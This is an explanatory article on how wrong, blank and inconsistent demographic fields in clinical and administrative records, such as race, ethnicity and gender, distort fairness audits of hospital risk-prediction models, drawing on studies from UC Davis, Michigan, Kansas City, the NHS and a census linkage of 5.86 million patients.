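# Errors and gaps in the demographic fields of clinical and administrative records, and how they distort fairness audits

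## What a fairness audit needs from demographic records

A fairness audit compares a model's predictions or errors across demographic groups. In a hospital, the model is typically a program that turns a patient's record into a risk score. The auditor sorts patients into groups by a demographic field, the place in the record that stores race, ethnicity, sex, gender or a similar attribute. The auditor then calculates the same metric for each group and subtracts one result from the other to get the group gap. Any problem with the field affects how patients are sorted, so an auditor can calculate the gap correctly and still be comparing the wrong sets of people.

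Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. Published fairness audits are much less common. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

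### Who runs an audit

UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, audited its own model, which estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned hospital admission or emergency visit over the next 12 months. Patients who score 60 or more go onto a list. Care managers, with guidance from each patient's clinician, decide who might benefit from extra care, then contact those patients and assess their needs. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with a year of later admissions and visits for 114,311 patients, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighborhood.

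Companies audit their own products too. Anterior described how it evaluates the fairness of its automated system for prior authorization (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment) in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who were outside researchers, ran the audit that most later work cites. They used the records of 49,618 primary care patients to examine a commercial algorithm, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

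US law pushes hospitals toward fairness audits without quite requiring them. Under section 92.210 of title 45 in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, covered health organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age or similar attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk that their use discriminates. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the regulator that enforces the rule, lists auditing a tool's real-world performance as one possible step but does not require any particular step. A court voided the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but the Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the voided provisions.

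### The metrics and the data behind them

The calculation needs three values for each patient: the model's prediction, the true outcome and the patient's demographic group. *Fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes audit software that takes a table of these values as input. In the notation used here, $R$ is the risk score, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model flags the patient, $Y=1$ means the patient has the outcome, and $A$ is the group.

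| Metric | Formula for group $a$ | In words | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ | Share of the whole group whom the model flags | No |
| True positive rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$ | Share of those with the outcome whom the model flags | Yes |
| False positive rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$ | Share of those without the outcome whom the model flags | Yes |
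| Positive predictive value | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a)$ | Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | Yes |
| Calibration | $E[Y \mid R=r, A=a]=r$ for every $r$ | Of patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% have the outcome | Yes |

Of the five fairness measures, an auditor can calculate only the positive prediction rate on the day the model runs. The other four require outcomes, which took 12 months at UC Davis. All five require each patient's demographic group.

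Most of these metrics correspond to a fairness criterion. Demographic parity requires equal positive prediction rates across groups, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that many fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible, so the auditor has to choose among them based on the clinical use.

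In the UC Davis results, which group the model appears to favor depends on the fairness measure. Among patients who went on to have an unplanned admission, the model had flagged 51% of the Black patients and 39% of the white patients, so the true positive rate favored Black patients. But the model was miscalibrated and understated Black patients' risk relative to white patients', since Black patients were admitted more often at the same predicted risk. Flagged Black patients were also more likely to be admitted than flagged white patients (a positive predictive value of 34% against 20%), and Black patients had a higher false positive rate (10% against 7%). The positive prediction rates, calculated from the published figures, were about 13% for Black patients and 9% for white patients.

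Much of this pattern probably comes from a difference in underlying risk, since 8.9% of the Black patients had an unplanned admission, compared with 4.4% of the white patients. In a higher-risk group, more people clear a fixed threshold, including people who turn out not to need the help. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that when groups differ in health, even the best possible predictor will not usually perform equally well for all of them, and concludes that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness. A gap between groups is a reason to investigate, and so is the absence of a gap when their underlying risks differ.

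A model can look well calibrated overall and still be wrong for some patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a model that had no detectable overall error on synthetic patient data but under-predicted illness in a subgroup with a third of the patient-years. Black patients were over-represented in that subgroup.

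The true positive rate deserves the most attention when a model directs extra care to patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue this for hospital readmission models, reasoning that a high-risk patient whom the model misses goes home without support, while a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. But estimating the rate requires a lot of data, since only patients with the outcome count toward it. UC Davis had 415 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in its audit, but only 25 of them had an unplanned admission. The estimated true positive rate for that group was 48%, with a confidence interval from 28% to 69%, so the model could be serving them better than any other group, or worse.

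### A worked example

Suppose that 20,000 patients have the outcome, 1,000 of them in group 1 and 19,000 in group 0. The model flags 700 patients in group 1 and 15,200 in group 0. The true positive rates are 70% and 80%, and the gap is

$$\frac{15{,}200}{19{,}000}-\frac{700}{1{,}000}=0.80-0.70=0.10,$$

or 10 points. The overall true positive rate is 79.5%, so a hospital that looked only at the total would see almost no sign of the trouble in group 1. Chance is not much of a worry at this size: a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 13 points.

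That interval, though, assumes that all 20,000 patients are in the right group, and it does not widen if some are not. Errors also affect group 1 much more, since 100 misplaced patients would equal a tenth of group 1 but only about half a percent of group 0. Roy and colleagues observe that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small. A faulty demographic field is another possible explanation.

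### Which group is the right one

The recorded group is the group that a record assigns to a person. To check whether it is correct, an auditor usually compares it with the self-identified group, the one the person names when asked directly. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* describes self-identification as the gold standard and as the preferred method in US federal standards. Misclassification means that the recorded group differs from the self-identified group. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which electronic records correctly identified only 70.9% of the people who called themselves Black.

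Deferring to the patient makes sense because race and ethnicity are social categories that no blood test can settle, and the person concerned usually knows most about the matter. For the same reason, the patient's answer is not a fixed truth. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* states that there will never be an absolute gold standard, but that anyone looking for inequities must pick some reference. That study used the parents' report, and a teenager might well have answered differently.

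A patient's recorded race or ethnicity can also change just because the form does. US federal standards long called for separate questions on Hispanic ethnicity and race, and the government revised them in March 2024. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, report a concern that a single combined question could push Afro-Latino patients to choose between "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" when they would otherwise have given both. An auditor also cannot be sure whether a field records sex or gender if the field is not clearly defined. Rountree and colleagues define sex biologically and gender socially, and warn that researchers often leave such definitions vague.

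Often an auditor has two records for a patient but no self-report. If one hospital lists the patient as Asian and another lists the same patient as "other", the disagreement is called discordance, and it isn't enough to determine which record is right.

### Four faults

A demographic field can hold a *wrong value*. Tsalidis and colleagues describe clerks who decide a patient's race from a surname or appearance. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* reports that staff in England sometimes enter an assumed ethnicity, which later records repeat. This makes errors harder for an auditor to detect, because several records that agree may all come from one guess.

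A demographic field can be blank or contain an entry such as "Declined to Answer", which is equally useless for sorting cases into groups. In Anterior's evaluation, race or ethnicity was missing for 86.9% of 7,166 cases, which left 164 cases in the entire non-white group.

A *late value* is entered after a delay, so an auditor can easily mistake it for one that will never be entered. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives by ambulance, nobody can ask about ethnicity, and a clerk fills in the field at a follow-up visit two months later. An auditor who extracts the data in between finds the field blank, but can get the value by extracting the data again after the follow-up. The reporting delay is the time between the first chance to record the patient's group and its appearance in the data.

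Finally, a *person or an outcome may be absent* from the data. Someone who never sees a doctor has no record, and a patient who moves away during the follow-up year has a score but no outcome. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* lists differences in geographic coverage and care-seeking among the reasons health records misrepresent groups. Selection bias is the error that results when the people or outcomes in the audit sample differ systematically from those the model affects.

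A simple count can detect only one of these faults, blank fields, because a wrong value looks like any other value and a person without a record has no row in the data.

### Why the field is blank

The harm from blank demographic fields depends on the missingness mechanism, the process that determines which records have blanks. Let $M=1$ when the field is blank, and let $X$ be the rest of the record, including the outcome and the model's prediction.

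Fields may be blank *at random*, meaning the probability that an entry is missing, $P(M=1)$, is the same for every patient. This would happen if a file transfer dropped the ethnicity entry from one record in twenty, regardless of whose it was. The patients whose ethnicity is still recorded would then be a smaller but representative sample.

Blanks may instead be *explained by observed data*, so that $P(M=1 \mid A, X)=P(M=1 \mid X)$. Gupta and colleagues found that patients of unknown race at UC Davis had clinical conditions that make it hard to answer survey questions. If patients with the same diagnoses are equally likely to have a blank whatever their race, the auditor can account for the blanks by adjusting for diagnosis.

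The hardest case is a blank that *depends on the missing value itself*. Among patients whose records are otherwise identical, members of one group leave the question unanswered more often, perhaps because no box on the form fits them or because they distrust the clerk who asks. Statisticians call the three mechanisms missing completely at random, missing at random and missing not at random. The term "missing at random" is misleading, since blanks of that kind can be very uneven across patients.

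An auditor cannot distinguish the last two mechanisms using the incomplete records alone, because doing so requires the missing values. This is a problem for complete-case analysis, the most common way of handling blanks, which drops every record with a blank field. The UC Davis team dropped 31,470 patients, 21.6% of the total, because they were missing a score, gender, race or neighborhood index. The team had first found no substantive differences between patients with and without missing values. That check is worth making, but it can only compare patients on the values that were recorded.

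### Errors that follow the outcome or the prediction

Similarly, errors in the recorded group $A^{*}$ can be differential, meaning that within a true group, the chance of misclassification $P(A^{*}\neq A \mid A=a, Y, \hat{Y})$ changes with the outcome or the model's prediction. A clerk who guesses a patient's group at registration, before anyone knows the outcome or prediction, may well make errors unrelated to either.

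Suppose care managers phone every patient the model flags, confirm their details and correct any wrong race entry. In the worked example, the 700 flagged patients in group 1 would then have accurate records, but any wrong entries among the 300 patients the model missed would remain. Because the model's output determines whose race entry gets checked, the missed patients are more likely than the flagged ones to be left out of group 1 in the records.

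### When the outcome is wrong

The outcome measure can be wrong even if every demographic field is accurate. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited used past health spending as a proxy for illness. Less money goes to Black patients than to white patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm under-identified Black patients for additional care. Better race data would not have fixed this, and an auditor who also treated spending as the true outcome could easily have missed it.

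Undiagnosed illness distorts the audit in a similar way. Suppose group 1 in the worked example also includes 200 ill patients whom no doctor has diagnosed and whom the model does not flag. The audit still shows a true positive rate of 70%, because these patients count as healthy. The real rate is 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, and the real gap is about 22 points. The same patient's record can both lack a diagnosis and have faulty race data, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed or asked about their race.

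## How demographic fields are filled in and how often they are wrong

Before calculating any metric by group, an auditor should find out how the demographic field was filled in, then measure how often it is wrong. The order matters because the cause of an error usually determines which patients it affects. A clinic whose form has no Hispanic option misclassifies all of its Hispanic patients, while a clerk who guesses from appearance misclassifies a few patients in many groups. A single error rate for the whole hospital would hide both patterns.

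### Who fills in the field

Hospitals generally intend to record demographic information as patients report it. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (Proumen, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at a teaching hospital in central New York, where a registration clerk asks the patient and types the answer into the record. This process fails if the clerk forgets or is too uncomfortable to ask, or if the patient can't or won't answer.

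Registration staff sometimes guess a patient's race or ethnicity instead of asking. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, report that staff at their Kansas City children's hospital sometimes did this to avoid an awkward question. Gutman, Lion and colleagues (2023), in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, studied a children's emergency department in Florida where staff could fill in the field by observation. Observation is especially unreliable for children, because a child may not share the race of the adult with them. Of the 29 children whose race or ethnicity differed from their parent's, 23 (79%) had a wrong or blank entry, compared with 18% of the other children. Guessing may not explain all of that difference, since the researchers could not tell which entries staff had guessed.

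Outside medicine, officials often decide a person's race themselves. Derek Ouyang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, cite a study that linked criminal justice records to census data and found that the two disagreed in 10% of state prison records and 17% of court records.

### What the form allows

Even careful patients can choose only from the options on the form. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 169 public health data systems in New England, 57 of which had a field for race but not for ethnicity. A Hispanic patient in one of those 57 systems can be recorded only under a race or as "other".

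Separate questions on race and ethnicity also cause problems, because some parents identify their child only as Hispanic. When Gutman and colleagues gave parents one combined question, 31 identified their child as Hispanic, and 16 of those chose no race. The hospital's form required an entry in both fields, and its records had listed 11 of these 16 children as "other race" and most of the rest as White.

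Field labels can also mislead staff. The Kansas City record had a field called "Ethnicity" whose only real option was Hispanic, and another called "Nationality" that was meant for ethnic background. The "Nationality" field was optional, so staff did not always ask about it.

Even a well-designed form can produce wrong data. The hospitals in Florida and New York both used software that let clerks select several races, but neither correctly recorded any multiracial patient in the sample, including all 17 multiracial children in Florida. Proumen and colleagues suggest that clerks may not know the option exists, or that patients feel they should pick the one best answer. An auditor should therefore look at the form and also count how often staff use each option.

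### What happens after the entry

Someone has usually recoded a value before it reaches the auditor. Free text such as "Jamaican" has to go into a standard category, and Ouyang and colleagues note that record systems differ in how they do this. Analysts also reduce several answers to one. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues describe "race bridging", in which an algorithm assigns a multiracial person to a single race based on what earlier multiracial respondents chose when a survey forced them to pick one.

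Simpler rules have similar effects. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Gary Freed and colleagues compared the records of three Michigan health systems with parents' answers. For part of their analysis, they counted any child with both White and Black entries as Black. That is defensible, but a different rule would put the same child in a different group, so the auditor needs the original entries and the mapping as well as the final categories.

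Old values also persist. Staff in Kansas City entered race at a child's first visit, so a teenager's entry might date from infancy. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* compared children's race in a large health plan with their birth certificates. It traced most disagreements to blank fields and to multiracial children whom the plan had classified from one parent's race. Without those two causes, the share of children with the correct race would have risen from 66.4% to 95.7%.

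### Medicare, Medicaid and records outside the US

Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has long taken its race field largely from Social Security records. Before 1980, the Social Security application offered only white, Black and other, so many older patients could not have chosen Hispanic or Asian when they applied. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues note that Medicare also uses BISG, a method that estimates race from surname and address. They cite a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets, some of which used such estimates, misclassified more than 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

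Each state runs its own Medicaid program for people with low incomes, so the quality of Medicaid data varies by state. About one in five beneficiaries has no recorded race or ethnicity. Ouyang and colleagues cite some states where Medicaid and census data disagree for more than 10% of people with an entry in both. An auditor who combines data from several states can easily mistake a difference in record-keeping for a difference between groups.

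In England's National Health Service (NHS), family doctors and hospitals both record patients' ethnicity. *Completeness and usability of ethnicity data* found a usable entry for 78.7% of patients in a primary care database, 86.3% in hospital data, and 97.1% in the two combined. Combining sources fills gaps but also brings in any errors from each source.

Ethnicity entries in NHS records conflict more often for patients in smaller ethnic groups. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* examined 19.6 million primary care patients with a recorded ethnicity, and 3.1% had at least one entry that conflicted with their latest one. The figure was 1.1% for patients whose latest entry was White, 14.6% for Black patients and 32.2% for patients in the "Mixed" category. Hospital data look worse. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital entries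 disagreed with self-assigned ethnicity for 74% of "Mixed" records.

Some countries do not record ethnicity. The Netherlands has long used the countries of birth of a person and their parents instead, so the grandchildren of immigrants are not counted in the minority group. For years Dutch statistics also sorted people into "Western" and "non-Western" backgrounds, which classified white Afrikaners from South Africa as non-Western and people of Japanese descent as Western. An audit that relied on these categories would measure something quite different from self-identified ethnicity.

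### Sex and gender fields

Many records have one field for legal sex and a newer one for gender identity. Proumen and colleagues surveyed 117 inpatients and found the gender identity field blank for 100 of them. Two of the other 17 entries were wrong. Six patients called themselves transgender or gender neutral, but the hospital had listed only one patient as transgender and none as gender neutral. A study of 49,314 admissions in Chicago found gender identity missing for 76%.

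The legal sex field is usually complete, so auditors tend to use it instead of gender identity. In the New York sample, the two differed for seven patients, six of whom were the transgender and gender-neutral patients. Legal sex was therefore a reasonable substitute in this sample for comparing men and women. But auditors cannot use it to measure how a model performs for gender minorities, because it groups them with the men and women. The sample was small and came from one hospital, and the study did not test how often the legal sex field contains a clerical error.

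### Three sets of federal categories

US records also differ because the federal government has changed its standard categories twice. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets them, issued standards in 1977 and revised them in 1997 and 2024.

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | One category | Two categories | Two categories |
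| Hispanic | Separate question or an option in a combined one | Separate question preferred | An option in one combined question |
| Middle Eastern or North African | Part of White | Part of White | Its own category |
| More than one answer | No | Yes | Yes |

OMB (2024) replaced the 1997 standard in March 2024. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the revision was still in effect and gave agencies more time to comply. They now have until September 28, 2029, to change their forms, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. Agencies must also submit plans for the change, and OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for those plans to March 28, 2027.

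The revision may never take full effect. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that a Trump administration official had confirmed a review of the 2024 standard, after which the government could decide not to use it. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reported that the administration has since proposed that the census stop asking about race. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* adds that the proposal also covers ethnicity and applies to the 2030 count. If the proposal goes ahead, the 2030 census will not update the race and ethnicity data that researchers most often use to check other records.

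Hospitals have more freedom than federal agencies to choose their race and ethnicity categories. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to collect race and ethnicity but only encourages them to use the federal categories, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*. Auditors will therefore see a mixture of old and new categories for years. If a hospital adopts the 2024 form halfway through an audit period, some Middle Eastern patients will move from the White group into their own group, and both groups' metrics may shift even if the model performs as before.

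Other Middle Eastern patients will probably stay in the White group. Two of Freed's three health systems already had a "Middle Eastern or North African" option. In one, parents chose it for 51 children in the sample, but the system had listed only 8 of those children that way and 33 as White. The other system had listed 35 of 62 correctly.

### Building a table of recorded against self-identified group

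After learning where the field came from, the auditor measures its error. This requires a sample of patients whose group is known from a better source, usually their own answer. The auditor counts the patients in each combination of recorded and self-identified group. The table below shows Freed and colleagues' counts for one Michigan health system, with the hospital's entry in the rows and the parent's answer in the columns.

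| Hospital's entry | American Indian or Pacific Islander | Asian | Black | White | Other | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Pacific Islander | **8** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Asian | 0 | **33** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 35 |
| Black | 1 | 0 | **188** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 193 |
| White | 11 | 2 | 16 | **906** | 7 | 3 | 945 |
| Other | 10 | 13 | 38 | 43 | **73** | 24 | 201 |
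| Blank | 3 | 14 | 22 | 95 | 15 | 3 | 152 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 265 | 1,045 | 100 | 31 | 1,537 |

Two measures summarize each group. With $A$ for the self-identified group and $A^{*}$ for the recorded group, they are

$$\text{sensitivity}=P(A^{*}=a \mid A=a), \qquad \text{predictive value}=P(A=a \mid A^{*}=a).$$

Sensitivity is the share of a group's members whom the hospital recorded correctly, which the auditor finds by reading down a column. The hospital correctly recorded 188 of 265 Black children, a sensitivity of 71%. Predictive value is the share of patients under a label who belong there, which the auditor finds by reading across a row. Of the 193 children recorded as Black, 188 were Black, so the predictive value was 97%.

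An audit of this hospital's Black patients would therefore include almost nobody by mistake, but it would leave out 77 of the 265 Black children. The hospital had listed 38 of them under "other", 16 under White and 1 under American Indian or Pacific Islander, and had left the field blank for 22. The audit result for Black children will still be about right if the model works equally well for those left out, but the model may well perform differently for them if the hospital failed to record their race because they came in rarely or in an emergency.

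The hospital's records were less accurate for the smaller groups. Sensitivity was 52% for Asian children and 24% for American Indian and Pacific Islander children. The hospital listed more American Indian and Pacific Islander children as White (11) than it recorded correctly (8). The "other" group had a predictive value of 36%. It contained 43 White children and 38 Black children, so a metric calculated for "other" would not describe any real group of patients.

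The auditor also has to decide whether a blank counts as an error, as it does in the sensitivities above. When blanks are excluded, sensitivity rises from 71% to 77% for Black children and from 87% to 95% for White children. Both versions are useful because blanks and wrong values need different remedies, but figures from two hospitals are comparable only if both treat blanks the same way.

Accuracy at one hospital is also a poor guide to accuracy at another. In the other two Michigan systems, sensitivity for Black children was 90% and 91%. For Hispanic children, it was 81%, 79% and 33% across the three systems. The system with 33% sensitivity offered ten ethnicity options and had recorded 109 of the 203 Hispanic children as non-Hispanic. Its reference data were also incomplete, because a fifth of its parents left the ethnicity question blank.

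### Why published accuracy rates differ

Much of the variation in published accuracy rates comes from how each study defines a match.

| Study | Patients | What counted as a match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed and colleagues | 4,333 children | Exactly the same races | 41% to 78%, by health system |
| Freed and colleagues | The same children | The same broad race after merging categories | 79% to 88%, by health system |
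| Cowden and colleagues | 561 children | The same race and ethnicity, with "multiracial" as one value | About 75% |
| Gutman and colleagues | 206 children | Exactly the same races and ethnicity, with blanks as errors | 73% |
| Proumen and colleagues | 117 patients at one hospital | The same race | 87% |

Gutman and colleagues' figure for Hispanic children shows how much the error rate can depend on what counts as an error. The hospital had a wrong entry for 27 of the 31 children (87%), but it had correctly marked 25 of the 31 as Hispanic. Most of the errors were in the race field, often because the form required a race that the parent had not given. An auditor who only compares Hispanic with non-Hispanic patients would therefore face far less error than the 87% figure suggests.

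Data on multiracial patients are poor by almost any definition. Cowden and colleagues asked families about their child's race and ethnicity, and then whether they would use any other words for the child's heritage. Families gave more than one identity for 27% of the children, compared with 12% in the hospital's records. When a child had only one identity, the hospital recorded it correctly 94% to 98% of the time for Black, Hispanic and White children. When the child had another identity as well, the hospital was correct 55% of the time for Black children and 33% of the time for both Hispanic and White children. Families described 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, always together with another identity, and the hospital had listed only 6 that way.

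The reference answer for a child also depends on who gives it. Of 96 teenagers in Kansas City who named at least one identity, 18 had a caregiver who gave a different answer, though the answers often differed only in detail, such as one person adding "Hispanic" to "Mexican". If a hospital asks parents at registration and an auditor later surveys the teenagers, some answers will probably differ even if neither has made a mistake.

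### Checking 5.86 million patients against the census

Surveys of a few hundred patients provide little information about the smallest groups. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this limitation by linking primary care records from 2010 to 2021 with individual answers to the US census and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The link used names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, but not race. The linked data covered 5.86 million patients from 1,290 practices, all with a race or ethnicity in the census data.

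The practices had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of these patients. Of the 4.72 million patients with an entry in both the practice records and the census data, 8.0% had entries that disagreed. The rate falls to 5.4% if a partial match counts as agreement, for example when the practice listed a patient as Black and the census answer was both Black and White. The errors made the patients look less diverse than they were. Two thirds of the patients whose entries disagreed were White in their practice's records, but only 15% were White in the census data.

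These averages hide very large differences between groups. The table gives the study's reported share of blanks, along with sensitivity and predictive value calculated from its counts. Both measures use the census answer as the reference and exclude blanks.

| Group in the census data | Blank in practice records | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17.7% | 98% | 93% |
| Asian | 35.2% | 86% | 91% |
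| Pacific Islander | 39.1% | 57% | 18% |

Black children in Michigan were missing from their recorded group, but the recorded Pacific Islander group has the opposite problem as well. Practices listed about 12,700 patients as Pacific Islander, and the census data agreed for only about 2,300 of them. This can happen even when very few patients get the wrong label. If $p$ is a group's true share of all patients, $s$ is its sensitivity and $f$ is the share of everyone else who wrongly gets its label, then

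$$\text{predictive value}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f(1-p)}.$$

Here $f$ was only 0.22%, but Pacific Islanders were just 0.087% of the patients, so wrong labels outnumbered correct ones by more than four to one. An auditor therefore can't apply one hospital's predictive value to another hospital with a different mix of patients.

Among patients with an entry in both sources, the census data listed about 126,000 as multiracial, but the practices recorded only 640 of them that way.

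Ouyang and colleagues then recalculated how common 50 diagnoses and other health events were in each group, first with the practices' entries and then with the census answers. The choice of source affected group differences for all 50, most clearly for type 2 diabetes. In the practices' records, 13.7% of Pacific Islanders and 12.4% of White patients had the diagnosis, a gap of 1.4 percentage points before rounding (confidence interval -0.3 to 3.0). An analyst with only these records could reasonably have concluded that there was no difference. With the census answers, the rates were 17.0% and 11.5%, a gap of 5.5 points (confidence interval 3.0 to 7.9).

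About four fifths of that change came from the higher rate for Pacific Islanders. Patients whom only the practices recorded as Pacific Islander were less likely to have diabetes, which had lowered the group's rate. More than 20% of the patients recorded as Pacific Islander in both sources had diabetes. The rest of the change came from White patients with a blank field. Only 7.1% of them had a diabetes diagnosis, so the White group's rate fell once the census data placed them in it.

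These gaps are in diagnosis rates, so a fairness audit of a model's errors on the same patients would not necessarily be wrong by four points. But among Pacific Islanders in the census data, diabetes was more common in those whom practices recorded correctly than in those with a wrong or blank entry. An auditor of a diabetes model therefore could not assume that errors in the field were unrelated to the outcome. The two may be related because patients with diabetes see doctors more often, which gives staff more chances to correct an entry, but the study was not designed to test this.

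Some of the errors clearly came from particular practices. Of the 135,810 patients whom practices listed as non-Hispanic but the census data listed as Hispanic, 28.4% came from just ten of the 1,290 practices. The researchers suspect that some practices had no option for recording ethnicity. Of the multiracial patients listed under a single race, 85.8% came from practices that had more than 1,000 patients but listed none as multiracial.

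Discordance and blanks were also more common in practices with a larger share of non-White patients. A fairness audit is therefore likely to have the worst data where it has the most patients from minority groups.

### Whether the census answer is correct

The linkage study uses the census as its reference. But one person fills in the census form for the whole household, so a patient's entry may be a spouse's or parent's answer rather than self-identification.

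A person's recorded race or ethnicity can also differ from one Census Bureau survey to another. Ouyang and colleagues found 270,230 people who had answered both the 2020 census and the American Community Survey between 2019 and 2022, when the two used similar questions. Race or ethnicity differed between the two for 5.1% of them. Among 4.84 million people who had answered more than one census since 2000, it differed for 7.2%. The researchers therefore avoid calling the census answer the truth.

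Some people change how they identify. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites an analysis of five US surveys that asked the same adults about their race several years apart. About 4% of those who first answered White or Black later changed their answer, as did 12% of Asian respondents, 20% of Hispanic respondents and 52% of those who first reported mixed race.

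Of the 8.0% discordance, about 3 points may come from faulty forms and procedures and about 5 from the fluidity of racial identity. This split is based on the discordance dropping to 5.4% when partial matches are allowed, which is close to the 5.1% between the two census sources. The researchers offer the split as a possibility but warn that the two figures may describe largely different people. The comparison also slightly favors the practices, because it allows partial matches in their records but not between the census sources.

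The evidence that the practices' records are wrong is stronger for the smallest groups. Pacific Islander and multiracial entries agreed much more often between the two census sources than between the census and the practices, so changes in how patients identify can't explain most of the mismatch. For White and Black patients, the rate of disagreement is low, and an auditor has less reason to prefer one source.

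Auditors should not expect records to agree perfectly with any reference, and a mismatch of a few percent does not prove bad record-keeping. It also helps to choose a reference that suits the audit's purpose. If the concern is that staff treat patients differently because of how they look, the group staff perceive may be more relevant than the one the patient would name.

### When the same patient comes back

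An auditor without a reference can still check whether a hospital records the same race and ethnicity for a patient at each visit. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, studied patients who visited emergency departments at the same Michigan hospital or health system at least twice in three years. The recorded race or ethnicity changed between visits for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children.

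The study's published counts imply that the entry changed for less than 1% of White adults and about 38% of multiracial adults. White patients still made up 32.3% of the adults whose entry changed, and multiracial patients only 17.7%, because there were far more White patients to begin with. Among children, the entry changed for about 5% of those first listed as Black and 22% of those first listed as "other".

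Entries that rarely change can still be wrong, since later records may repeat a wrong first guess. Freed and colleagues found that 12% to 21% of children in three Michigan systems had a race entry that did not match their parent's answer, even after merging categories. The two studies covered different patients, and the second counted blanks as mismatches, but the contrast suggests that comparing records across visits reveals only part of the error. The 1.7% and 7.0% figures also exclude conflicts between separate health systems, which the data could not show.

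### Warning signs an auditor can check without a reference

The most useful check is to count the patients in each category at every clinic or practice, because a hospital-wide total can hide a broken form. A large practice with no recorded multiracial patients almost certainly has a problem with its data. In the linkage study, about 2.7% of patients with an entry in both sources were multiracial according to the census. At that rate, a practice with 1,000 such patients would have about 27 who are multiracial. Even if the true share were only 0.5%, the chance of finding none among 1,000 unrelated patients would be $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. A practice that records almost no Hispanic patients in a neighborhood with many Hispanic residents is similarly suspect.

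A group can also be suspiciously large in the records. The practices in the linkage study listed nearly twice as many Pacific Islanders as the census data did, even though the census figure included patients whose field was blank. An auditor could compare recorded groups with the local population to decide which entries to examine first, though a mismatch wouldn't prove that the records were wrong, since a clinic's patients may differ from the people who live nearby.

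An oversized "other" group usually means that staff or patients could not find a suitable option. In the Michigan system in the table above, the hospital recorded 201 children as "other", but only 100 parents chose that category. If those entries include free text, the auditor may be able to use it to move some patients into a proper category.

If a group's recorded share of patients jumps in one month, a new form or new software is a more likely cause than a sudden change in who is ill. If most entries date from a patient's first visit and never change, staff probably aren't confirming them. An auditor should also check when each value was entered, because a field that is blank today may be filled in later.

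Ouyang and colleagues found no significant relationship between a practice's share of blank fields and its discordance, so a practice that fills in every field may still fill in many of them wrongly. Large practices did no better than small ones. Auditors who rank sites by completeness, which is easy to measure, could therefore trust the wrong sites.

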